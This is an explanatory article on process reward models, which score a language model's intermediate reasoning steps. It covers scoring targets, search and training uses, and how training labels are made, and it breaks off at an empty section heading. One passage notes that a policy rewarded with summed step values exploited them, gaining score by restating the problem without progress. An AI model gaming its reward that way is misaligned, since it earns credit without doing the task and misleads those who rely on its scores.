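# How reliable process reward models are as heuristics for scoring reasoning steps

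## What a process reward model is and what it means to call it a heuristic

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that grades the intermediate steps of a solution, usually one that a language model is writing. Language models do better on multi-step problems when they write out their reasoning before answering, but an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong. A PRM scores each step as it is written, before there is a final answer to check. Developers use the scores to choose among finished solutions, to guide a search through unfinished ones and to reward a model during training.

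Researchers disagree about how far to trust the scores. Some consider a step score a sound estimate of how promising a partial solution is, while others consider it a rule of thumb that works well enough under light use but fails once a search or a training run relies heavily on it. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and from small models whose weights anyone can download, so conclusions about other subjects and the largest models are weaker.

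### One solution, scored step by step

The documentation for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes a worked example. On Friday, neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on Sue's lawn. On Saturday, they take a third of them back, paint these white and return them. On Sunday, they add 18 more pink ones. How many more pink flamingos than white ones are there now? The correct answer is 24, because 12 pink flamingos remain from Friday, 18 new ones make 30, and 6 are white. The solution in the example contains an error partway through.

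| Step | Content of the step | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On Friday there are 18 pink flamingos. | 1.00 |
| 2 | A third of 18 is 6, which leaves 12 pink. With the 6 repainted birds back, there are 18 pink and 6 white. | 0.19 |
| 3 | Another 18 pink birds make 36 pink and 6 white. | 0.98 |
| 4 | 36 − 6 = 30, so the answer is 30. | 1.00 |

To produce these scores, the software places a special marker after each step, and the PRM computes the probability that the marker belongs to a "positive" class. Step 2 mistakenly counts the six repainted birds as both pink and white, and the score drops there. It then returns to 1.00 on the final answer, which is wrong. Steps 3 and 4 add no new mistake, because their arithmetic is correct given the false total they start from, so whether a high score there is an error depends on how one interprets the score.

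The verdict on the whole solution depends on how one combines the four step scores. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tried six rules in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, including the last score, the lowest score, the average and the product. In the flamingo example, the last score is 1.00 and the average is 0.79, while the lowest score and the product are both about 0.19. The same four scores therefore support opposite verdicts here, though one example can't show how often this happens.

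### Terms, uses and origins

The *policy* is the language model that writes the reasoning. A *step* is one segment of its text, usually ended by a line break, and a *prefix* is the problem together with the steps written so far. A *rollout* is one sampled completion of a prefix to a final answer. Twenty rollouts from the end of step 1 above would give twenty finished solutions, some ending in 24 and some not. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives a single score to a finished solution. In the survey *Reasoning Language Models* (2025), an ORM estimates P(final answer correct | the whole chain of steps), and a PRM estimates P(step *t* correct | the problem and steps 1 to *t*). Some people train PRMs to estimate something other than this second probability.

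The scores have the least influence in *best-of-N*, where the policy writes N full solutions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In a *search*, the scores decide which unfinished solutions the policy continues. Beam search, for instance, extends several prefixes by one step in several ways, keeps the few highest-scored results and drops the rest, so the policy never completes the dropped ones. When the scores serve as a *reward in training*, the policy itself changes to write steps that score well. A scoring error in best-of-N can lead the developer to pick one bad solution, but in training the policy can learn to keep writing steps that wrongly score well.

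The name and the basic comparison between PRMs and ORMs go back to Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, whose 2022 paper *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions. Steps before the mistake were labeled correct and the rest incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels. The team then had the policy generate 96 solutions per problem and used a reward model to choose among them. With the PRM, 14.1% of final answers were wrong, compared with 14.8% with the ORM, which is nearly a tie. Among right answers, the share that rested on faulty reasoning fell from 11.4% under majority voting (taking the most common answer) to 3.5% with the PRM and 4.4% with the ORM. The ORM's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer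 labels it had trained on. The team also used the scores to train the policy. At each step the policy generated 96 candidates and the highest-scored one was kept, and the policy then trained on the resulting solutions.

About six months later, OpenAI published the result that made PRMs popular. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected a much larger set of human step labels, PRM800K, and moved to MATH, a set of competition problems. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM selected a correct one for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 newer science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 candidates each, the PRM scored 72.9% and the ORM 63.8%.

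But the two models had trained on different data. The ORM's set was ten times larger, and the PRM's was skewed towards convincing wrong answers. So Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that replaced the human labellers with the large PRM and trained all the reward models on identical solutions. The models trained on step labels still did better at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a step label shows where a failed solution went wrong, whereas an ORM has to infer it. They attribute the earlier near-tie to scale, since a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

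The accuracy figures from Lightman and colleagues are now out of date. Chatziveroglou (2025), in *A\*-Decoding*, measured a small open model, Qwen3-8B, at 79.6% on the MATH500 problem set with a single attempt per problem and no reward model. The comparison between kinds of supervision has held up better. But Lightman and colleagues tested how well a PRM chooses among *finished* solutions, and a PRM could do that well while scoring half-finished ones poorly.

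### Heuristic functions and the guarantee of A*

Search researchers used the word "heuristic" long before language models existed. A search program looks for a path from a start to a goal through a network of points, or nodes, and there are usually far too many paths to try them all. Poole and Mackworth, in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 3.3*, define a heuristic function h(n) as a nonnegative estimate of the cost of the lowest-cost path from node n to a goal, and say it must be efficient to compute. The usual example is the straight-line distance to the destination in a route planner.

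The best-known algorithm to use one is A*, from Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, published in 1968. For each open node it adds the cost already paid, g(n), to the estimate of what remains:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

A* then continues from the node with the smallest total. It is attractive because of a theorem, restated in *Correction to "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths"*, that it finds a minimum-cost path whenever any path exists, provided h never exceeds the true remaining cost. A heuristic that meets this condition is *admissible*.

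Poole, Mackworth and Goebel give the core of the proof in a few lines in *Computational Intelligence Chapter 4, Lecture 3*. When A* picks a complete path, that path's total equals its actual cost, since no cost remains. Every unfinished path had a total at least as large, or A* would have picked it first. Because h never overestimates the remaining cost, finishing any of those paths must cost at least its total. None of them can therefore have a lower cost than the path A* picked.

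The argument depends on the direction of the heuristic's errors and hardly at all on their size. In an example from Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Informed (Heuristic) Search*, one node has an estimated remaining cost of 3 although no path leads from it to the goal. The heuristic is still admissible. A* may waste effort around that node, but it still returns the right answer. An overestimate on the best route is worse because it can push that route behind an inferior one, which A* may then return.

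A PRM's scale is reversed, with a high score meaning a promising prefix, so the counterpart of admissibility is that the PRM never scores a prefix below its true worth. Overrating a prefix then wastes some computation, but underrating one may make the search miss the only path to the answer. No learned PRM is guaranteed to meet this condition, because training reduces its error over a set of examples without ruling out a score that is far too low on a particular prefix. Meeting it would also not be enough to make a PRM useful. A scorer that gave every prefix 1.00 would meet it without guiding the search, just as h = 0 everywhere is admissible but, as Chatziveroglou points out, gives A* no guidance.

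Chatziveroglou's method takes its order of exploration from A*, but A*'s optimality theorem does not apply to it. The method sets h to one minus the PRM score, which he describes as a local estimate of quality rather than a distance to the goal. He acknowledges that this gives up strict admissibility for a more informative signal. The accumulated cost g grows by the amount of every improvement in the score. It follows that a rise in the score leaves the total f unchanged, while a fall raises f permanently. In the flamingo solution, the later scores of 0.98 and 1.00 would not reverse the increase in f from step 2. That is appropriate because step 2 is wrong, but a sound step that got 0.19 by mistake would carry the same permanent penalty. The method also keeps only a fixed number of prefixes at each depth, five in the main experiments, and discards later arrivals whatever their scores.

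### Two meanings of the word

In search theory, a heuristic is any estimate that guides a search, whether rough or exact. Nilsson's textbook *Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* points out that the best possible heuristic equals the true remaining cost, but that computing it might require a complete search at every node, which would save nothing. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) uses the true remaining cost as a heuristic in some experiments and notes that estimates closer to it generally make the search more efficient.

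For language models, the exact method is to run many rollouts from each prefix and count how many end correctly, which takes a lot of compute. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) estimates that making one training example with such a search can take up to 20 million generated tokens (word fragments), or cost hundreds of dollars. The method also works only where someone already knows the answer. A PRM is a heuristic in the sense that it estimates the result of this search with a single prediction, using much less compute.

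In ordinary speech, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that often works but isn't guaranteed to. Hart and colleagues knew this meaning in 1968, when they contrasted a "mathematical approach", which had guaranteed results, with a "heuristic approach", which used knowledge of the problem to save effort. When people call PRM scores "just heuristics", the rule-of-thumb meaning is the one in dispute.

The missing guarantee does not settle that dispute. Nilsson's book acknowledged that an estimate that breaks the lower-bound rule may be easier to compute and may reduce the number of nodes a search visits. Much useful engineering relies on such estimates. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, holds that the success of any search "hinges on the quality of its reward function", and this quality has to be measured.

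### Three possible states of affairs

Cinquin and colleagues describe three cases that the measurements might show. They treat a PRM's score as an estimate of the probability that a prefix is *viable*, meaning that at least one continuation leads to a correct and validly reasoned solution. Other researchers measure the score against other targets, but the same three cases apply.

If the scores always rank the possible next steps in the true order, search is easy in principle, because it can repeatedly take the highest-scored step. The only obstacle is that nobody can list every step a policy might write next, so the search has to choose from a sample.

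A PRM may also be able to tell a good complete solution from a bad one but score the intermediate steps badly. Cinquin and colleagues call this the worst case they can still work with. It then makes sense to generate complete solutions and keep the one with the highest final score, ignoring the intermediate scores.

Alternatively, the scores on unfinished work may be useful but noisy, rating some good prefixes too low and some bad ones too high. Following the scores then helps on the whole, but a search that follows them too strictly discards good prefixes. Cinquin and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a search guided by such scores should maximise. In their tests, the PRM from the flamingo example falls somewhere between this case and the one where only final scores count.

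How reliable a PRM's step scores are depends on which of the three holds, and on what kind of problem. Best-of-N requires good scores only on finished solutions. Step-by-step search also requires good scores on partial solutions, and training requires scores that stay good as the policy changes in response to them.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common test that checks step scores directly. It uses 3,400 solutions that human experts examined for mistakes, and a scorer has to identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. The scorer's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a scorer that approves everything gets zero. The flamingo scores would pass this test, because any cut-off between 0.19 and 0.98 singles out step 2. But if best-of-N ranked solutions by their last step's score,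 the same solution would tie with the best correct ones.

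## What the score is supposed to measure

The flamingo solution passes one test and fails the other because the two tests use the step score to measure different things. ProcessBench takes the score as a judgment of whether the step is correct, while ranking solutions by their last score takes it as a prediction of whether the final answer will be correct. Researchers have trained PRMs to estimate both quantities and at least two others, often under the same name, so a score can be accurate for one target and badly wrong for another. *FunPRM* (2026), which applies PRMs to code, gives each partial solution a "correctness score", defined as the likelihood of reaching a correct final answer.

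### Four targets

Let s be a prefix, a the next step, and π the policy that writes whatever follows. The simplest target is *correctness*, which concerns only the step itself:

C(s, a) = 1 if a contains no mistake given s, and 0 otherwise

A PRM for this target outputs the probability that C is 1. The definition does not involve the policy, so the correct score is the same whichever policy continues the solution. The definition is less clear after a first mistake, as in steps 3 and 4 of the flamingo solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Qwen team built the PRM that scored that solution. In their first trials, they deleted every step after the first one labeled wrong, reasoning that the validity of later steps no longer mattered.

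*Viability* looks ahead to what could still happen:

W(s, a) = 1 if at least one continuation of s and a reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise

Taken literally, this test excludes almost nothing, because a policy can always write that the work so far is wrong and start again. The test is useful only with a limit on length or attempts, or with an added requirement, such as Cinquin and colleagues' condition that the reasoning be valid.

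*Value* replaces "could" with "how often":

Qπ(s, a) = P(π reaches the correct answer | s followed by a)

The value of the prefix s, Vπ(s), is the same probability before step a is added. A step only adds text, so Qπ(s, a) is also the value of the longer prefix that includes a.

*Advantage*, or progress, is the change in value that the step brings about:

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

The advantage runs from −1 to 1, and a step that makes no difference gets zero. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly sorts the field into correctness-based, value-based and "potential-based" rewards. A potential-based reward, such as the advantage, is the change in some quantity from one prefix to the next.

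### Three steps from one prefix

In this made-up example, a policy has a 60% chance of solving a problem from its current prefix and could write any of three next steps.

| Next step | Chance the policy writes it | Correct? | Viable? | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 40% | Yes | Yes | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Starts a sound but hard route | 20% | Yes | Yes | 0.40 | −0.20 |
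| Makes a mistake the policy usually repairs | 40% | No | Yes | 0.70 | +0.10 |

The third row could arise if the policy picks an easy method but makes an arithmetic mistake, then catches it when checking its work. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes this pattern, where a wrong step earns a high score because the policy later corrects itself. It also describes the pattern in the second row, where a correct step earns a low score because the policy later fails.

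The first two steps tie on correctness, and the third scores lower. All three tie on viability. The flawed step has the highest value, and the sound but hard route has the lowest. Ranking by advantage gives the same order as ranking by value, because advantage is each step's value minus 0.60.

Value and advantage can rank candidates differently when the candidates come from different prefixes, as they normally do in beam search. Suppose a second prefix has a value of 0.30, and one step from it raises this to 0.50. That step ranks third by value, behind the steps at 0.70 and 0.60, but first by advantage, at +0.20. A search that keeps two candidates would therefore keep this step only if it ranked by advantage.

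The target also determines how to combine step scores into a single score for a finished solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If the scores are values, the last one should be used alone because it already takes the earlier steps into account. For example, if three successive prefixes each have a value of 0.60, the product is about 0.22, although the policy still succeeds 60% of the time. In best-of-N tests, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score picked better solutions than the product or the minimum for PRMs they trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum did better than the last score for PRMs they trained on judgments of correctness.

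### When a score is a sound estimate of value

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, call value functions "arguably the most principled" way to define a process verifier, which is another name for a PRM. A score needs three properties to deserve that description. It has to name the policy whose success it predicts. It has to match what that policy does, so that if someone collects many prefixes with scores near 0.60 and runs rollouts from them, about 60% end correctly. And it has to be *consistent*, meaning that the value of a prefix equals the average value of its possible next steps, weighted by how likely the policy is to write each one:

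Vπ(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Qπ(s, a), summing over the next steps a

The invented example satisfies this condition, because 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.60. If a PRM gave the flawed step 0.90 and left the other scores alone, the average would be 0.68, so at least one of the four scores must be wrong. Detecting this doesn't require knowing the answer to the problem. But consistency alone doesn't make scores accurate, since a PRM that gave 0.60 to everything would also pass. To guarantee accuracy, finished solutions must also score 1 when right and 0 when wrong. If they do, and every prefix's score equals the weighted average of its successors' scores, then working backwards from the endings shows that every score is the exact value.

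Rohatgi and colleagues study a sampler that generates text step by step, choosing each step in proportion to the policy's probability for it times its score. They prove that if the scores are consistent, the error in the sampler's output stays comparable to the error in the scores, however long the text is. They also show, with an example that can be worked out by hand, that small errors can accumulate when the scores are inconsistent.

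A policy writes a long string of letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. Suppose the scores are perfect except that they are 10% too high for any acceptable prefix ending in a. The sampler then writes a about 52.4% of the time instead of half the time. Over 10,000 letters, that makes about 238 extra a's, compared with a standard deviation of only 50 from chance. The inconsistency is visible in the scores because, after an acceptable prefix ending in b, the average score of the next steps is 5% higher than the score of the prefix. Every string the sampler writes is still acceptable, so in this case the error changes only the mix of outputs.

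Ordinary training doesn't specifically encourage a PRM's scores to be consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues make this point about value estimates fit by regression. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) makes a similar point about conventional PRMs, which learn to classify each step without modeling how neighboring prefixes depend on each other.

### A value belongs to a policy

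The 0.40 for the hard route is one policy's chance of success. A stronger policy might finish the same route 95% of the time and recover from the flawed step 80% of the time, which would rank the hard route higher. A policy that rarely notices its own mistakes might recover from the flawed step only 20% of the time. The steps are identical in all three cases, but their values depend on the policy. A PRM that learned values from one policy's rollouts can therefore mislead a search over another policy's solutions, even if every score was exact for the first policy. The same problem arises in training, because each update changes the policy and therefore the values the PRM should predict.

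Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, try to get around this by changing the target. They note that in ordinary reinforcement learning the reward for a step depends on the best policy, so one has to learn the reward and the policy together. Their alternative assumes that training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. Under that assumption, rollouts from the starting policy are enough to compute the right step score for the best policy. For a prefix from which the starting policy succeeds with probability p, the score works out as

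r = (1/η) · ln(1 − p + p·e^η)

where η sets how weak the penalty is. As η approaches zero the score approaches the value, p. As η grows, the score approaches 1 for every prefix that has any chance at all, which is viability. With η = 2, a setting they used for one of their two datasets, the restatement, the hard route and the flawed step would score 0.79, 0.63 and 0.85. With η = 10, which they used for the other, the scores would be 0.95, 0.91 and 0.96. The order never changes, but nobody should read 0.95 as a 95% chance of success. In best-of-N tests, PRMs with this target beat earlier ones by about 1 percentage point on the GSM8K word problems and by 2 to 3 on MATH.

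### Correctness or progress

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team hold that a PRM should judge correctness. They describe PRMs as "deterministic evaluators of current step correctness" and distinguish them from value models, which they call "predictive estimators of future solution potential". They argue that a step is either right or wrong, so labeling a fully correct step below 1 because the policy later failed blurs the line between good and bad steps. By this standard, the hard route deserves full marks and the flawed step deserves none. In their experiments, a PRM trained on human judgments was the best at locating mistakes, which is closer to judging correctness. One trained on rollouts was the best at choosing among finished solutions, which is closer to predicting success, but only by about a percentage point.

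Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, instead treat step scores purely as a means of getting more final answers right. A policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, so they doubt that rewarding correctness helps most. Correctness also doesn't distinguish between two correct steps, so a search that relied on it alone would not favor a useful step over another restatement.

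They also object to plain value, because it mixes up how good a step was with how promising its prefix already was. In their example, a beam that keeps two prefixes retains a step that lowered its prefix's chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raised its prefix's chance by 0.20, because the first prefix started from a higher value.

With exact values and one attempt to finish, this objection would be weak, since a prefix with a 50% chance of success is not a better bet than one with 70% merely because it has recently improved. The case for progress depends on practical limits. Searches can keep only a few prefixes, and if all of them descend from one promising start, nothing is left to fall back on when that start turns out to be a dead end. Setlur and colleagues accept that the problem disappears when the beam has unlimited room. They also keep value in their formula and add progress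 to it, scoring each step by what they call the *effective reward*:

Qπ(s, a) + α · Aμ(s, a)

Here μ is the prover, the policy whose chances of success are used to measure progress, and α sets the weight given to progress. A *process advantage verifier* (PAV) is a model that predicts the second term.

### Why the prover should be neither weak nor very strong

Using the policy itself as the prover adds no new information in reinforcement learning. The standard update already compares each step with the average from its prefix, so adding the policy's own advantage changes the size of the expected update but not its direction.

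An expert prover is a poor alternative because it can solve the problem after either a good step or a bad one, so its chance of success hardly changes and the advantage is close to zero everywhere. A prover too weak to solve the problem after either step also gives zero advantage. Useful provers succeed after some of the policy's steps and fail after others.

Setlur and colleagues make this precise with a family of provers that they build from the policy. A Best-of-K prover samples K solutions and returns a correct one if there is any, so its value is

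Q(Best-of-K) = 1 − (1 − Qπ)^K

The table applies this formula to two invented pairs of steps and shows the gap between the prover's values for the better and worse steps in each pair.

| K | Hard problem (policy's values 0.02 and 0.05) | Easier problem (policy's values 0.40 and 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.33 | below 0.001 |
| 200 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

On the hard problem, raising K separates the two steps better until the prover succeeds from both. On the easier one, every increase in K makes the steps harder to tell apart, so no single K is best for every prefix. The formula also preserves order, so a Best-of-K prover always ranks steps from the same prefix in the same order as the policy's own value. The flawed step in the earlier example would still come first. Only a different model with different strengths could rank it lower.

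Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one training update improves the policy. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the policy's possible steps, and falls when the prover's advantages are high for different steps than the policy's. A prover weaker than the policy can therefore still help. The proof assumes that updates are very small and that the value of every possible step is known exactly. Under those assumptions, as they acknowledge, values and advantages give the same result. The theorem thus supports their advice on choosing a prover, but not their preference for progress over value.

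They also ran a toy experiment with exact values, in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five numbers. Training with the effective reward needed about a tenth as many samples as training on the outcome alone, but only when the prover's strength was in a middle range. Outside that range, the advantages were close to zero on most prefixes.

### What process advantage verifiers achieved

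The main experiments date from October 2024 and used Gemma 2, a family of open Google models that are now old and weak. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned the versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the MATH problems, then ran beam search with a Best-of-4 prover. Accuracy was 8 to 10 percentage points higher than when an ORM chose among complete solutions. In the paper's summary, they report that the search was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient as the ORM method, but in the detailed results they report ten times for the two smaller models and five times for the largest.

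The comparison with an ORM changes both the scorer and the way it is used. Beam search on value alone is a more informative baseline, and the PAV was still about eight times as compute-efficient as that baseline on the 9B model. Prover strength mattered roughly as the theory predicts. For the 2B policy, a Best-of-4 prover beat both Best-of-2 and Best-of-32 at every beam size. The 27B policy did better with the 9B model as its prover than with itself.

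The reinforcement learning experiments covered only the 2B and 9B models. Training with PAV scores raised their accuracy by 11 and 15 percentage points over the starting policies, at least 7 points more than training with outcome rewards. It also needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy as training with outcome rewards. The 2B model was the best prover for both. Earlier attempts to use automatically labeled PRMs as training rewards had gained only 1 to 2 points over ORMs.

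One of their side experiments suggests that some of the progress term's benefit may come from compensating for errors in the learned values. On the 9B model, they tested how well the scores on an unfinished solution predicted whether it would end correctly, and the effective reward predicted this better than the learned value did. That could not happen if the learned values were exact, because an exact value is the probability of success given the text so far, and no other score computed from the same text can predict the outcome more accurately. The prover in this test was also Best-of-4, whose values they calculated from the learned values with the formula above, so the progress term was computed entirely from the PRM's own estimates for two neighboring prefixes.

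Later researchers have kept the idea of progress but changed how they estimate it. *AgentPRM* (2025) applies it to agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many turns, and argues that a score should combine "promise" (value) with "progress" between steps. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) still uses PAVs as a baseline. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter policy with the change in estimated usefulness from one prefix to the next as the reward, and compares this with using a conventional PRM's step score minus 0.5.

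### What theory guarantees about the advantage

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give theoretical support for part of the case for scoring progress. They consider training that rewards the sum of the step scores along a solution. If the scores are the exact advantages of a policy, whichever policy that is, this training has the same optimal policy as rewarding the final outcome directly.

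The reason is that the intermediate values cancel. Each advantage is the value after a step minus the value before it, so summing the advantages adds and subtracts each intermediate value once. The total is the final outcome minus the prover's value at the start, and that starting value is the same for every solution to a given problem. Values used as rewards do not cancel, so restating the problem three times from a prefix worth 0.60 adds 1.80 to the total of values but nothing to the total of advantages. Setlur and colleagues saw a real policy exploit this when they rewarded it with a strong prover's values.

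The cancellation also explains how any prover can be valid even though Setlur and colleagues found that the choice of prover matters so much. If a prover succeeds from every prefix, every step has an advantage of zero except a wrong final answer, which has an advantage of −1. If a prover never succeeds, every step has an advantage of zero except a right final answer, which has an advantage of +1. Both provers in effect reward only the final answer, so the goal is still correct, but the policy gets no guidance on the steps before it.

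To show that values can mislead, Jia and colleagues construct a problem with two successive choices. The first leads to place b or place c. The second gives a reward of 1 or 0 at b, and 2/3 or 1/2 at c. The policy that supplies the scores goes to b, and makes the worse second choice at either place. The table shows the reward a learner would receive on each route if it made the better second choice.

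| Route | Actual reward | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximizes the sum of values goes through c and loses a third of the available reward, while one that maximizes the sum of advantages goes through b. But under both targets, the first step to c scores 1/2 and the first step to b scores 0, so a search that commits to the best-scored first step wrongly chooses c either way. The theorem covers totals over whole solutions in training, so it doesn't guarantee good results for a search that picks one step at a time.

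Real PRMs only estimate the advantage, and for them Jia and colleagues bound the loss compared with the best policy:

loss ≤ 2H·√(C·ε) + δ

H is the number of steps, ε is the average squared error of the scores on the data used to check them, and δ is the shortfall from imperfect training. C measures coverage, as the largest factor by which any policy could visit a step more often than it appears in the data. The bound is informative only when the scores are very accurate and coverage is good. With 20 steps, a typical error of 0.01 per score and perfect coverage (C = 1), it allows a loss of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. With C = 100 it allows a loss of 4, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1. Good coverage is especially hard to get for language models, because each prefix contains all the text before it and a policy can easily write prefixes that are missing from the data.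 Jia and colleagues also point out that when the state is the full text so far, covering single steps becomes essentially as hard as covering whole solutions.

Their main result casts doubt on how much step-level feedback is needed. A learner working from a fixed dataset with good coverage can learn about as well from outcome rewards alone as from rewards for every step, and the amount of data it needs grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. This does not extend to a learner that gathers its own data as it goes, for which *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the gap between outcome feedback and step feedback can be exponential.

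## Where the training labels come from and how they go wrong

A PRM learns from labeled reasoning steps. The labels determine which of the four targets its scores approximate, regardless of what its developers intend, and errors in the labels can carry over into the scores.

### From solutions to a scorer

Most developers build a PRM in four stages. First, a language model, called the policy, generates many solutions. In the first trials by Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team, models with 7 and 72 billion parameters generated six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems with known answers. Second, software splits the solutions into steps; Zhang's team split them at each blank line. Third, a person or a program labels the steps. Finally, the developers take an existing language model, replace the part that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs one number,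 and train the result to match the labels.

Because the split is mechanical, a step can contain more than one claim. Step 2 of the flamingo solution correctly subtracts 6 from 18 but then counts the six repainted birds twice, and the whole step gets a single label.

Training adjusts the PRM to make a loss as small as possible. If y is the label of a step and r is the PRM's score for it, both between 0 and 1, the two common losses are

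cross-entropy = −Σ [y · ln r + (1 − y) · ln(1 − r)]

squared error = Σ (r − y)²

where the sums run over all labeled steps. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. For a step with label 1, lowering the score from 0.90 to 0.01 raises the cross-entropy from 0.1 to 4.6, but the squared error only from 0.01 to 0.98.

Under both losses, the best score for a group of prefixes that the PRM cannot tell apart is the average of their labels. Label errors that cancel out over many examples therefore increase the amount of training data needed but do not shift the scores. Errors that tend to go in one direction shift the scores however large the dataset is.

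### Human labels

OpenAI's labelers for PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. The instructions required a neutral step to be appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to check. A positive step also had to make progress toward the solution, and all other steps were negative. The labels therefore reflect progress a little, as well as correctness, but OpenAI got its best results by counting neutral steps as positive, which removes that distinction.

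The labelers could see the final answer but no worked solution, because OpenAI did not want to bias them toward one way of solving the problem. In an early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, they chose among several candidate next steps and could write their own if all were bad. This often led to long runs of true statements that made no progress toward the answer. In the main phase, they read finished solutions and stopped at the first step they rated negative. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After it removed quality-control items and unfinished tasks, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained.

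Human labels contain errors too. To join the main phase of labeling for OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, a labeler only had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test items. OpenAI mostly showed labelers solutions that received high scores from its current PRM but ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen solutions. But only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the correct answer, so steps in the dataset are more likely to be wrong than similar-looking steps in ordinary solutions. A PRM trained on them may score ordinary solutions too low.

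### Labels from rollouts

To avoid the cost of annotators, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". From the end of each step, a model called the completer runs several rollouts, and software compares their final answers with the known one. If k of n rollouts end correctly, the step gets one of two kinds of Monte Carlo label:

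hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

soft label = k / n

The hard label estimates a step's viability, and the soft label estimates its value when the completer continues from it. The completer was LLemma-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues used it to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, with eight rollouts per step. They trained their PRM on the hard labels for convenience, because an ordinary language model can learn them as two special words meaning "has potential" and "no potential".

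The method replaces annotators with a large amount of computation. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that eight rollouts per step come to 80 rollouts for a ten-step solution. Most developers stop at about eight per step because of the computation required.

### Sampling error

Eight rollouts are a small sample. If the completer has a 10% chance of success from some prefix, all eight fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the hard label then marks the step as wrong even though the prefix is viable.

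A soft label is also imprecise. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, note that the number of successes in n rollouts follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The standard error of the soft label is √(V(1 − V)/n), where V is the true value. With V = 0.5 and eight rollouts this is about 0.18, so the same prefix could easily get a label of 0.25 or 0.75. The table shows how both errors shrink as the number of rollouts grows.

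| Rollouts per step | Chance of a hard label of 0, value 0.02 | Chance of a hard label of 0, value 0.10 | Standard error of a soft label, value 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 43% | 0.18 |
| 16 | 72% | 19% | 0.13 |
| 32 | 52% | 3% | 0.09 |
| 64 | 27% | 0.1% | 0.06 |

The problem is worse for labels that measure progress, because an advantage is the difference between two noisy values. In the earlier three-step example, the flawed step raised the value from 0.60 to 0.70. With eight rollouts before the step and eight after it, the estimate of this 0.10 gain would have a standard error of about 0.24.

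Sun and colleagues prove that a soft label, the share of rollouts that succeed, is an unbiased estimate of a prefix's value, and that no other unbiased estimate from the same rollouts has a lower variance. A PRM trained on enough soft labels for similar prefixes can approach the true values.

Hard labels instead average 1 − (1 − V)ⁿ, which is the value of the Best-of-K prover from the previous section with K equal to the number of rollouts. A PRM that perfectly fits hard labels from eight rollouts therefore predicts the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. It scores a prefix with a value of 0.10 at 0.57, and prefixes with values of 0.50 and 0.90 both at almost exactly 1. Such a score can help identify hopeless prefixes, but it is little help in choosing the better of two decent ones.

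### Errors that more rollouts do not remove

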